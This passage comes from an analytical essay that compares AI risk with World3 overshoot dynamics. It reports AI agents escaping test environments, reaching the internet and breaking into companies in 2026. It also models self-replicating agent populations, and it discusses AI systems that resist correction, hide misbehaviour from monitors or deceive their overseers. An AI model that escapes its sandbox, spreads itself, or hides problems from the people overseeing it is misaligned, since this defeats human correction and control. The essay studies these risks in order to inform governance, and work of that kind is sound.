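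Some critics worried less about Astra than about the companies that might copy it. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts feared other companies would take its design further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and asked him to lead work on an industry standard. According to Gizmodo, Pachocki had co-authored a 2025 paper that called monitoring a model's reasoning valuable but "fragile".

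A developer could reverse this loss quickly by designing and training its next model to be easier to read. That might mean accepting a weaker or more expensive model, though, and a company in a close race will be reluctant to do that alone. How long the loss lasts may therefore depend more on competition than on technology.

### Standards that fall under competition

*Limits to Growth* counts "eroding goals" among the symptoms of overshoot. People who keep missing a standard come to accept a lower one, and the next failure then looks normal. A possible case in AI came in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards fell short.

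Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that it was high. Longer laboratory trials didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, since a RAND report had called the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible".

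Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. Instead, it separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They add that a footnote in the earlier version of the policy would have let the company weaken its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. Since February it has started from a lower standard than before, which it will raise if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

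They also describe how the old pledge could distort judgment. Reaching a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive, because they think honest limits are better than promises a company won't keep. But they worry that other developers, many of whom modelled their own policies on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse.

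According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

This is only partly a case of eroding goals. Anthropic weakened its promise about future models but kept its current practice, and competition was one of several reasons. A clearer case would be a company that removed a safeguard already in use because a rival didn't have it.

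Companies can also raise each other's standards. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later required developers to publish such plans. Anthropic's new policy commits the company to a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

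In principle, companies can restore a lowered standard in a day, and a law would make it harder to lower again. Trust returns more slowly, and a government or rival that expects a company to abandon its promise under pressure has less reason to make one of its own.

### Systems that nobody can afford to switch off

Control also weakens if people could still withdraw an AI system but would find it too costly. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) calls a decision irreversible when reversing it would have a high physical, strategic, legal, financial or political cost. By this definition, irreversibility is a matter of degree and can grow.

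Shu and Wei describe how an organisation can gradually lose control of the work it gives to AI. The organisation sends work to whichever person or system does it fastest and most cheaply at an acceptable quality. When AI gets the work, the organisation redesigns its tools around AI, cuts staff and lets its procedures for handling exceptions lapse. The AI may also improve with use. Each change makes it more sensible to send the AI more work and more expensive to take the work back, even if the original decision was a trial. The organisation might begin by letting AI recommend actions, then let it carry out the low-risk ones, then give it more tools, and eventually let it handle exceptions. Every step brings an immediate saving and gives up too little control for anyone to object.

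More use also means more chances of serious harm. If each action has a probability *p* of contributing to an irreversible loss, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one such loss in *N* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is about 10 percent after 100,000 actions and 63 percent after a million. An organisation that looks only at its error rate will not notice this increase, because the rate per action stays the same.

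Shu and Wei propose three boundaries as a counterforce. AI systems should have no authority over irreversible decisions, no direct control of critical resources such as weapons, energy systems or large computing clusters, and no ability to expand their own powers without outside approval. Shu and Wei prove that people stay in charge if all three boundaries hold. This result is unsurprising, because a system that meets these conditions has almost no power over anything important. The proof also doesn't show that the boundaries would be kept, and Shu and Wei's own account of small, reasonable steps explains why organisations might not keep them.

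Shu and Wei present no data and say researchers still need to calibrate the framework for particular industries. They suggest measuring how many actions in a workflow start with AI and how often people overrule it. Another measure is how much a pause disrupts AI companies. If each pause is more disruptive than the last because their own staff can't work without the models, dependence is growing.

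This loss is slow to reverse, since an organisation would have to hire and train people and rebuild its procedures. It becomes permanent in practice when withdrawing the AI system would do more damage than letting it keep failing. A hospital that had dismissed its radiologists, for instance, might keep using a system it knew to be faulty.

### Do the pauses of 2026 look like an oscillation?

After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, AI companies stopped and restarted several times.

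| Pause | What prompted it | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | An agent that gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | No incident, according to the company | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

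OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During the pause, it cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company repaired before it resumed training.

Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then. Smaller research projects continued. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, was moving more than 100 other employees, and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Amodei wrote of "costly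 delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

This looks like incident and correction, but it is not strictly an oscillation, because AI capability did not fall during any of these pauses. It stopped growing or grew more slowly, whereas the load on the forests fell when New England's mills closed. At a four-month doubling time, even a complete six-week stop would leave capability only about 21 percent lower than it would have been, and none of these pauses stopped all progress.

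Control capacity did recover. OpenAI's security was presumably better in October than in September, and Anthropic was repairing its systems before anything had forced it to. If developers raise the limit after each scare, and eventually before one, they could approach it smoothly. But capability also rises, so the repairs have to add more control than each new generation of models uses up.

The same events could also be the start of a collapse. In the worked example with an eroding limit, the load followed the same path for ten steps whether or not the limit was eroding. Counting incidents doesn't help much in telling which is happening, because a rise could mean weaker control or better detection now that companies have begun to look harder. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000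 test runs.

Other evidence would be more informative:

- **Whether repairs hold.** Agents reached the internet from OpenAI's systems in July and again in September, after the first round of fixes. A third case would suggest that repairs are not keeping up. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.
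- **How long incidents go unnoticed.** OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the Hugging Face attack began. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, and did so only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU. If monitoring is eroding, gaps like this should get longer.
- **Whether people can still do the work.** Companies could test reviewers without AI at regular intervals, and record how much work stops when they withdraw a model.
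- **Which way standards move.** Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. As UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) points out, Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. He has said that the wait may get longer. If it disappears the first time a rival takes the lead, that would be strong evidence of eroding goals.

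This evidence would reveal little about a failure that nobody could undo. Every incident in 2026 was small enough to repair, and they would have looked the same whether or not the next generation of models could do permanent damage.

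## Formal models of capability, control and regulation

World3 combines growth, limits, delays and erosion in one set of equations. Several researchers have combined some of these elements in models of AI, with conflicting results. In some models, a late response lets the gap between capability and control widen without end. In others, a delay, more money or even faster growth makes a catastrophe less likely. Each conclusion depends largely on one or two assumptions.

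### A system dynamics model of regulation

The model most similar to World3 comes from AI Safety Camp, an online research programme. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, June 2026) describes a simulation of how AI development leads to public harm and then to regulation. The simulation has three layers. Reality contains the technical and market forces that drive AI development, Perception contains present and future harms, and Response contains the politics, where lobbying, activism and public concern shape regulation. Regulation then feeds back to limit growth in the Reality layer.

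Four feedback loops do most of the work:

- AI capability speeds up its own growth, by providing better tools and attracting investment.
- Safety research also gains from capability, because researchers get better tools and more advanced systems to study. But more capable systems are also harder to control.
- Growing capability harms people now and raises the risk of losing control later. Both increase public anger, which leads to regulation.
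- Activists speed up the step from harm to regulation, and companies with money at stake obstruct it.

In the model, the path from an AI advance to a law has many steps, and some of the pressure to regulate is lost or delayed at each one. The model also has a loop that weakens regulation as AI spreads. The more the economy depends on AI, the more money there is for lobbying against a pause, which allows AI to grow further.

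These are most of the ingredients of overshoot, but the simulation is not evidence that AI will overshoot. WillPetillo and colleagues put every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. A capability of 1 means "full AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a very wide range of intellectual work), and at that point many of the model's assumptions fail. They replaced headline incidents, which come at unpredictable times, with a smooth average rate. When the model produced an outcome they found implausible, they reconsidered the logic behind it. This is a reasonable way to find mistakes, but it means the model's outcomes are plausible partly because they were checked against the modelers' own expectations.

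WillPetillo and colleagues also did no sensitivity analysis, for lack of time and suitable tools, so nobody knows which results would hold if the numbers changed modestly. They call such an analysis the natural next step and say that results that depend on precise settings would be a sign of error. Vermeulen and De Jongh did a sensitivity analysis of World3 within four years of its publication.

They value the diagram more than the output. They had to define each term precisely enough to calculate with it, which exposed assumptions they hadn't noticed. Someone who disagrees with a result also has to find the missing or mistaken link. Donella Meadows defended system dynamics on similar grounds.

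### A capacity and its limiter

WillPetillo and colleagues also built a much smaller model of a self-reinforcing process (the capacity) and something that restrains it (the limiter). They report that the outcome depends on how quickly the gap between the two adds to the limiter, compared with how quickly capacity accelerates. Capacity grows exponentially if the limiter's rate is lower, grows linearly if the rates are equal, and levels off if the limiter's rate is higher. Everything else in the model affects only the timing and the final level.

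Two equations reproduce all three results. They are a reconstruction from the reported behaviour, and the original may have a different form.

C′ = a(C − L)

L′ = b(C − L)

C is the capacity and L the limiter. Only the part of the capacity that the limiter doesn't cover, C − L, can feed further growth. The same uncovered part provokes people into strengthening the limiter. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the gap, G = C − L:

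G′ = (a − b)G

The gap therefore grows exponentially if b is smaller than a, stays constant if they are equal, and shrinks towards zero if b is larger. A constant gap adds the same amount to capacity every month, so capacity grows linearly.

If b is larger than a and the limiter starts at zero, capacity levels off at b/(b − a) times its starting level. Capacity rises 11-fold if the response is 10 percent stronger than the growth (b = 1.1a), but only doubles if the response is twice as strong (b = 2a). If the limiter starts late, capacity still levels off, but at a higher level.

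This result is hopeful for regulators because a response can start from nothing and still succeed. WillPetillo and colleagues conclude that shortening the path from incident to law is important, but adding "gain", a response larger than the problem that triggered it, is even more important. For example, politicians might act before voters demand it, or the public might overreact to an incident.

### Adding a delay

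The reconstruction assumes that the limiter responds to the gap as it is now. Suppose instead that it responds to the gap as it was T months ago, because that is how long detection, agreement and action take. The gap then obeys

G′(t) = aG(t) − bG(t − T)

To see whether the gap can close, we can look for solutions of the form e^(λt), as in the analysis of Hutchinson's delayed logistic equation. Substituting gives

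λ = a − be^(−λT)

The gap dies away only if every λ that satisfies this equation has a negative real part. Writing λT as x + iy and separating the real and imaginary parts gives

x = aT − bTe^(−x) cos y

y = bTe^(−x) sin y

If y is not zero, substituting the second equation into the first gives x = aT − y/tan y. For y between 0 and π, y/tan y is less than 1, so x is larger than aT − 1. If the response is strong, meaning bT is above e^(aT − 1), a solution of this kind always exists. Weaker responses have a solution with y = 0 and x at least aT − 1.

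However strong the response is, part of the gap therefore changes at a rate of at least a − 1/T. Once aT reaches 1, that rate is no longer negative, and no value of b makes the gap die away. Since a is 0.69 divided by the doubling time, aT reaches 1 when the delay is 1.44 doubling times, which is 5.8 months if capability doubles every four months and 10.1 months if it doubles every seven.

The next table applies this to a four-month doubling time. It gives the range of response strengths that would work or, if none would, the slowest achievable growth of the gap.

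| Delay | Responses that close the gap (b divided by a) | Best result if none does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 to 8.4 | |
| 3 months | 1 to 2.4 | |
| 5 months | 1 to 1.2 | |
| 8 months | None | Gap doubles every 14 months |
| 12 months | None | Gap doubles every 7.7 months |
| 22 months | None | Gap doubles every 5.4 months |

The gap grows if the response is too weak, but a response that is too strong makes it swing back and forth. People keep tightening the limiter after it has caught up, then loosen it because of old reports that it is too tight, and each swing is wider than the last. The advice to strengthen the response therefore has limits. A response five times as strong as the growth works well with a one-month delay but makes matters worse with a three-month delay. A longer delay narrows the range of response strengths that work.

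OpenAI announced its first pause 38 days after the attack on Hugging Face began, well within the workable range. New York's RAISE Act took 22 months to go from a bill to an effective date. In this model, no law that slow could stop the gap from growing, however strict.

That conclusion is too strong for the real world because the equation is unrealistic in several ways. Most importantly, it makes capability shrink and regulators relax their rules when the limiter exceeds the capacity. In practice, strict rules may stop capability from growing, but they rarely reduce it, and regulators can leave them in place.

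If capability never shrinks and the rules never loosen, a strong response can stop growth after any delay, though late. For example, with a 12-month delay, a four-month doubling time and a limiter that starts at zero, a response about 3.8 times as strong as the growth would stop growth 12 months after the response began. By then capability would be about 27 times the level that first prompted the response. If that level is still safe, the delay did no lasting harm. With a one-way limiter, the danger comes from the height of the first peak, as in the 2^(T/d) rule.

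Restrictions on AI don't always stay in place, however. The EU has postponed some of its requirements for high-risk AI, and OpenAI resumed training 11 days after its September pause.

Regulators who know how fast capability grows and what they have done since the last measurement can also estimate the present gap and respond to that instead of to old figures. This forecasting can in principle make up for any delay, but an error in the old measurement doubles with every doubling time that passes. The estimate also depends on an accurate growth rate, and in the autumn of 2026 METR's estimates of how much Anthropic had sped up ranged from 1.5 to 2.8 times.

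The equation also assumes that capability grows exponentially in a unit that regulators can match, which is true of METR's time horizon but not of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Nothing in the equation can erode the limiter. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability*, by contrast, lets AI systems that resist oversight weaken the monitoring meant to catch them. In its central run, such systems end up doing a substantial minority of AI work without taking over completely.

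### Delay inside the growth loop

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach the opposite result about delay, because they put it in a different place. They start from an equation for AI that does its own research:

A′ = cA^(1 + ε)

A is the quality of the AI software. The exponent ε is a measure of how much research speeds up when the workforce grows, minus a measure of how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Li and colleagues use illustrative values of 1.40 and 1.01, so ε is 0.39. Any positive ε makes A infinite on a definite date. With ε at 0.39 and a doubling time of about four and a half months, that date is about 17 months away.

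Such results have a poor record. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population data and found that the curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade. Li and colleagues present their dates as illustrations, not forecasts.

They then suppose that an improvement helps with research only after a delay D, which corresponds to Ord's generation time. With any delay, however short, capability never becomes infinite, for the reason Ord gives.

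Growth is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. An AI at 100 times its starting capability would reach 10,000 times after 6.4 months and 100 million times after a little over a year. With a one-month delay, each step would take 2.1 months. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei proposed would lengthen this kind of delay.

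Overshoot tends to be smaller when the growth loop is delayed, for example because a company is slow to use its new models, since people then have more time to respond. It tends to be larger when the response is delayed, for example because a regulator is slow to notice a problem.

Li and colleagues also ask how soon an ideal observer could tell an accelerating loop from steady exponential growth. The observer sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the starting pace, and accepts a 5 percent chance of error.

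| Size of each improvement | Average time until the observer can tell | Average time left before capability becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| 10 percent | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| A doubling | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |

The observer needs 130 improvements of 1 percent but only nine doublings, yet the doublings leave much less warning because they take longer to arrive and each one speeds up the next. Real regulators see far less than this observer, although they can use evidence that the model leaves out, such as a company's internal records. An acceleration made of a few big jumps could be nearly over before anyone was sure it had begun, which supports Ord's worry about large jumps between models.

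### Whether oversight keeps up

In the model used by Li and colleagues, moving a fixed share of AI workers from capability research to safety only postpones the date when capability becomes infinite. Moving half of them would push that date from about 17 months away to about 44. The share has to keep rising to slow the explosion to exponential growth, reaching 47 percent when capability is ten times its present level and 85 percent at a thousand times.

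Slowing capability this way doesn't guarantee that oversight keeps pace. Li and colleagues give oversight its own growth equation, with its own returns to labour and its own rate at which ideas get harder to find. The difference between these two numbers is the oversight exponent. If it is smaller than the capability exponent, the ratio of oversight to capability falls towards zero, and if it is larger, the ratio grows without limit. The share of the workforce doing oversight determines the long-run ratio only if the two exponents are equal.

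Suppose, for instance, the returns to labour in safety research are 1.2 instead of 1.40, and ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both fields. The oversight exponent is then 0.19, compared with 0.39, and oversight falls behind whether a company spends 10 or 90 percent of its effort on it. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, oversight falls behind exponential capability growth even though the share of workers doing it approaches 100 percent.

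They warn against concluding that a fixed safety budget is useless. Spending more changes how much time people have and when capability crosses a dangerous level, which may matter more than the long-run ratio of oversight to capability. That ratio is also only an assumed measure of safety. But the result is a good reason to measure how quickly safety research gets harder, as well as how much companies spend on it. The experiment in which Claude agents found ways to reduce misbehaviour did not measure either exponent.

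In this race, the share spent on oversight is either fixed or set by a formula based on capability, and oversight never slows capability down. No one notices that oversight is falling behind and responds, whereas the outcome of the capacity-limiter model depends entirely on someone doing so.

### Why companies may race towards a loss

Neither model explains who chooses how much to spend on safety. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), each company chooses how to divide its limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the company down.

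If the industry's resources stay the same but more companies share them, the industry spends a larger share on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. When there are more than a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

Racing to build AGI can be rational even for a company that would prefer that nobody built it. Suppose a company would gain 10 from reaching AGI first without a catastrophe, would lose 20 in a catastrophe whoever caused it, and thinks that AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing one. Its expected value from winning the race is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival wins, its expected value is −0.4 × 20 = −8. If the company believes that somebody will build AGI, it would therefore rather win the race. According to the University of Chicago Harris School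 (2026), this may help explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and also build it as fast as they can.

More resources for each company always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of companies. When there are few enough companies that reaching AGI is worthwhile, more resources also make AGI less likely to be catastrophic, because companies can do more safety work while also moving faster. With more companies than that, more resources make it more dangerous.

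This affects proposals to cap computing power, which assume that fewer resources mean less risk. In a market with few developers, a cap could leave each of them with fewer resources for safety. It would still delay AGI, but the race model's risk figure covers only the danger once AGI arrives, and a cap might increase that danger. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Credible commitments also help in the model, because a company that can prove it will go slowly gives its rivals a reason to slow down too. A promise that a company can drop under pressure, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, would help less.

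In the race model, companies anticipate one another's choices, so there is no regulator reacting to a gap and no delay in the reaction. The danger comes from the companies' incentives, which would lead them to move too fast even with perfect and immediate information. Changing those incentives would help, but shortening a delay would not.

### When faster growth lowers risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that people mainly concerned with the survival of civilisation should usually want faster technological progress. Most overshoot arguments assume that slower growth is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner trace this assumption back to *The Limits to Growth* and see it again in calls to pause AI.

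The argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of risk. State risk comes from living with a technology and builds up over time. Transition risk comes from introducing a new technology and builds up with each advance. Total state risk is the yearly risk at each level of technology multiplied by the years spent there, added up over all levels. Moving faster reduces those years, and so reduces total state risk. For example, if a dangerous stage carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each month and lasts 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is about 21 percent. At twice the speed, the stage lasts 12 months and the chance is about 11 percent.

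Stopping is the worst choice in that case, because if the yearly risk at today's level is above zero, staying there forever eventually makes a catastrophe certain. World3 has no equivalent, because its stabilized world stays within its limits and is safe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they give up a larger share of income to reduce risk. The yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls, which they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. In their simulation, the yearly risk is now about 0.1 percent and starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage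 points.

The policymaker in this simulation balances safety against consumption perfectly and adjusts without delay, so it is not surprising that there is no overshoot. *Existential Risk and Growth* includes a counterexample in which safety depends on time instead of technology. The yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks with time as 1/(1 + t)², so faster technology raises the risk without bringing safety any sooner.

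In the counterexample, suppose the risk starts at 10 percent a year. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the risks over all future years add up to 0.2, and the chance of survival is about 82 percent. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the sum is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

AI capability is closer to the counterexample if control depends on slow human work, such as passing laws and training inspectors, and closer to the main model if AI can do most of the safety research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their result requires all the relevant technologies to speed up together, including those that make people safer. A race that speeds up AI systems much more than the tools to control them doesn't meet that condition.

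They are more cautious about transition risk, where slowing down can help, hurt or make no difference. If each new model carries the same risk however quickly it follows the last, only stopping before the dangerous models reduces the total risk. If developing two models at once is more dangerous than developing them one after the other, going slower is safer. People may offset some of the added danger by being richer and more careful, but the paper's equation tends to exaggerate how much, because it assumes that one safety effort can protect against several simultaneous experiments. That is true of monitoring sewage for new diseases but not of safety equipment that every laboratory needs.

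*Existential Risk and Growth* argues partly that growth hastens strict regulation, so it is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies. A newer version of the paper, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, which still allows for growth that is too fast.

The Kuznets curve also depends on people keeping the power to respond. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that if powerful AI systems acquire fixed values before anyone recognises that growth is increasing the danger, people may not take the necessary measures. This matches the last premise of the overshoot argument, that the response comes too late, in this case because people can no longer change course.

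### What slowing down buys

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines safety research with the risk from each step in capability and the risk from living with each AI model. In Gan's model, slowing down spreads the same gains in capability over more months, which leaves the first risk unchanged but increases the second. Slowing down therefore helps only if safety researchers use the extra time to reduce the risk of later AI models.

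Gan tests whether a government could promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and to delay no advance by more than 12 months compared with full speed. The ceiling is close to the 1 percent that the AI Futures Project suggested as an example. The 12-month limit represents the lead over a rival, but the model does not include the rival. At full speed in the model, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way.

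Without any safety research, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings. If a company puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, so the full reduction takes about 17 months. The two promises allow 30 months, about 13 more than needed.

Gan's main plan is to do safety research first and develop AI afterwards. The safety research productivity it needs to keep both promises is at most 21 percent above the minimum any plan would need. It isn't necessarily the best plan, because safety research done later may be more productive. Waiting loses less time than it seems to, because computing power doubles every six months in the model. A company that starts a year late can follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of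 half, and use the rest for more safety research. One version of this plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to keep both promises. Customers lose all the AI services they would have had in the first two years, and 13 percent of the services' value over five years.

These percentages follow from judgments Gan took from the AI Futures Project. The 75 percent was an input, so the fall to 8 percent is no better supported than that figure. The plan also relies on lessons from early models still protecting people from much stronger ones, and Gan finds that both promises become harder to keep if those lessons lose value. Doing most of the safety research on weak models conflicts with Amodei's view that researchers learn little about the dangers until they can study capable models.

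The result depends most on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured how much it reduces risk. If it were half as productive as Gan assumes, the same 5.8 halvings would take about 34 months. The government would then have to break one of its promises, either by accepting more risk or by letting a rival catch up.

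## What the World3 comparison makes clear and what it hides

World3 links five sectors of the world economy, and none of the formal models of AI has as many parts. We can find out how much of its argument applies to AI by looking for a counterpart to each of World3's main categories.

| World3 category | What it does in World3 | Closest AI counterpart | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population and capital | Grow, press on the limits, then decline | AI capability, or the number of AI agents at work | Good for the growth, poor for the decline |
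| Nonrenewable resources | Run down as the economy grows | None | None |
| Pollution | Builds up and harms people and crops | AI systems that nobody can adequately control | Good |
| Absorption | Removes some pollution each year | Control capacity, which finds, corrects and stops such systems | Fair |
| Delays | Let growth continue past the limit | The time people take to detect a problem, agree and act | Good |
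| Erosion | Lowers the limit during an overload | Lost skills, unreadable models, weaker standards, dependence on AI | Partial, because most of these begin before any overload |

World3's reference run, which collapses for lack of cheap ores and fuels, has no equivalent in AI catastrophe arguments, because a shortage of chips or electricity would only slow AI down. The run with doubled resources, which ends in a pollution crisis, is a much closer match.

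The simulated economy also gets a warning that AI developers may not get. As wells run low, pumping water takes more energy, and as good land runs out, each new hectare of farmland needs more investment. *Limits to Growth* treats these increases as feedback that pushes the economy back towards its limits. For AI, the equivalent feedback is mostly political. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that societies may give up some growth in capability after a conspicuous harm, and that licences and mandatory tests act as gates developers must pass before going further. It also warns that development could move to countries with weaker oversight, which makes this feedback easier to avoid than a falling water table.

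### What collapses

In World3, the same two things, population and industry, grow and then collapse. The collapse is terrible for the simulated people, but it also reduces the load on the environment. Fewer factories emit less pollution, and the decline ends when the remaining population and industry are small enough for the damaged environment to support.

In most AI catastrophe arguments, capability doesn't fall. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares describes a scenario in which very smart systems keep running and rearrange the world for their own purposes, while "we die as a side effect".

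*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower version in which no system attacks anyone. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper and better, and companies that refuse lose out to competitors. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so consumers have less say in what it produces. GDP could grow rapidly throughout. In the milder outcome, people stay rich on dividends or government payments but lose their influence. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities.

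Kulveit and colleagues point out that even very harmful states and economies have depended on human work, so they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. An economy that ran on AI labour could continue without meeting those needs. In World3, collapse is a brutal balancing loop, and the danger in this argument is that AI labour would remove that loop.

The mismatch is smaller for AI as it exists now, because people still run the power stations and chip factories. A catastrophe that killed or scattered most of them would shut AI down too, much as in World3. How well World3 fits therefore depends on how much of the economy could run without people when the catastrophe came.

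### Pollution and invaders

Two other patterns match this kind of loss better than a population outgrowing its food. One is rising pollution, which can keep harming people after its source stops. Dutch farmers used a soil disinfectant on potatoes and flower bulbs until the government banned it in 1990. The disinfectant contained an impurity that, as far as scientists know, never breaks down in groundwater. According to a calculation for one area, the impurity already in the soil would reach significant levels in groundwater only after 2010, and would then contaminate it for at least a century. Similarly, once a company publishes an AI model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. The comparison is imperfect, because a pollutant doesn't multiply or look for new places to go.

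*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that an invading species may be "a more apt analogy" for AI than a predator, because predators and prey live in different ways, while developers design AI to do what people do. A native species that competes with a stronger invader usually ends up with a smaller role, if it survives. People have had this effect on many other species without intending to.

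An invasive species can wipe out native species without overshooting its own limit. Its population could rise smoothly to that limit and stay there, which is the safest of the four patterns in *Limits to Growth*. For AI, too, the important limit is the one people need it to stay within, which could be much lower than AI's own physical limits.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models such an invasion. In the model, AI agents break into computers and use them to start more agents, while people shut some down and others run out of computing power. When the agents work separately, the population grows only if each agent is skilled enough. When they share what they discover, larger groups succeed more often, so there can be a critical size below which the population dies out and above which it keeps growing, even if the agents are no more skilled. Ecologists call this an Allee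 effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone.

If Crawley and Tanaka are right, a safety test on a few agents is weak evidence about how thousands would behave. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published tests of agent teams on tasks related to cybersecurity used at most 16. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and don't claim that today's agents are near a critical size. The basic model also assumes that the agents never run out of computers to take over and that people shut down the same share of agents however many there are, though a large population would probably be easier to notice.

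### A threshold without mounting stress

Stress builds up in World3 long before growth stops, but loss of control over AI might happen in one step. A system could cooperate until it was able to resist correction, and people might notice nothing beforehand.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, expects "warning shots" to become rarer as systems get more capable, even if the systems don't become safer, because more capable systems are better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch. A drop in incidents could then look like progress on safety.

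The best reply is that the overshoot pattern already allows for thresholds. *Limits to Growth* gives the example of copper, which miners can extract from ever poorer ore until, below a certain grade, the cost suddenly rises. The book concludes that thresholds make delays more serious, just as sharp bends give a driver with faulty brakes even more reason to slow down. Carlsmith also expects weaker systems to misbehave in situations where people can catch them, and the break-ins of 2026 are the kind of warning he had in mind.

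Warnings may not be enough, though. Carlsmith gives the example of climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at a high level in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, but more than 30 years later the problem was still getting worse.

If crossing the limit once is fatal, the height of the peak is irrelevant, and the 2^(T/d) rule can only be used to work out how many doublings before the limit people must start to act. The delay then matters more, but the argument also depends on a limit that nobody has located.

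### A load that can hide

Carlsmith writes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't "trying" to avoid the cleanup. Unlike soil and ore, an AI system with harmful goals might work against the people trying to contain it.

*Limits to Growth* partly anticipates this by counting distorted signals, as well as late ones, as a cause of overshoot. In its example, a driver with a fogged windscreen overshoots a red light if the passenger lies. A deceptive AI system would count as a source of distorted signals.

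But in the book's car analogy, the false information doesn't become more convincing as the car speeds up. If AI systems get better at hiding problems as they become more capable, the delay grows while people are waiting. Suppose people would normally need six months to detect a problem and respond, capability doubles every four months, and each doubling adds *c* months to the response time. The response then arrives after 6/(1 − c/4) months.

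| Time each doubling adds | Response arrives after | Growth in capability by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 8 months | 4 times |
| 2 months | 12 months | 8 times |
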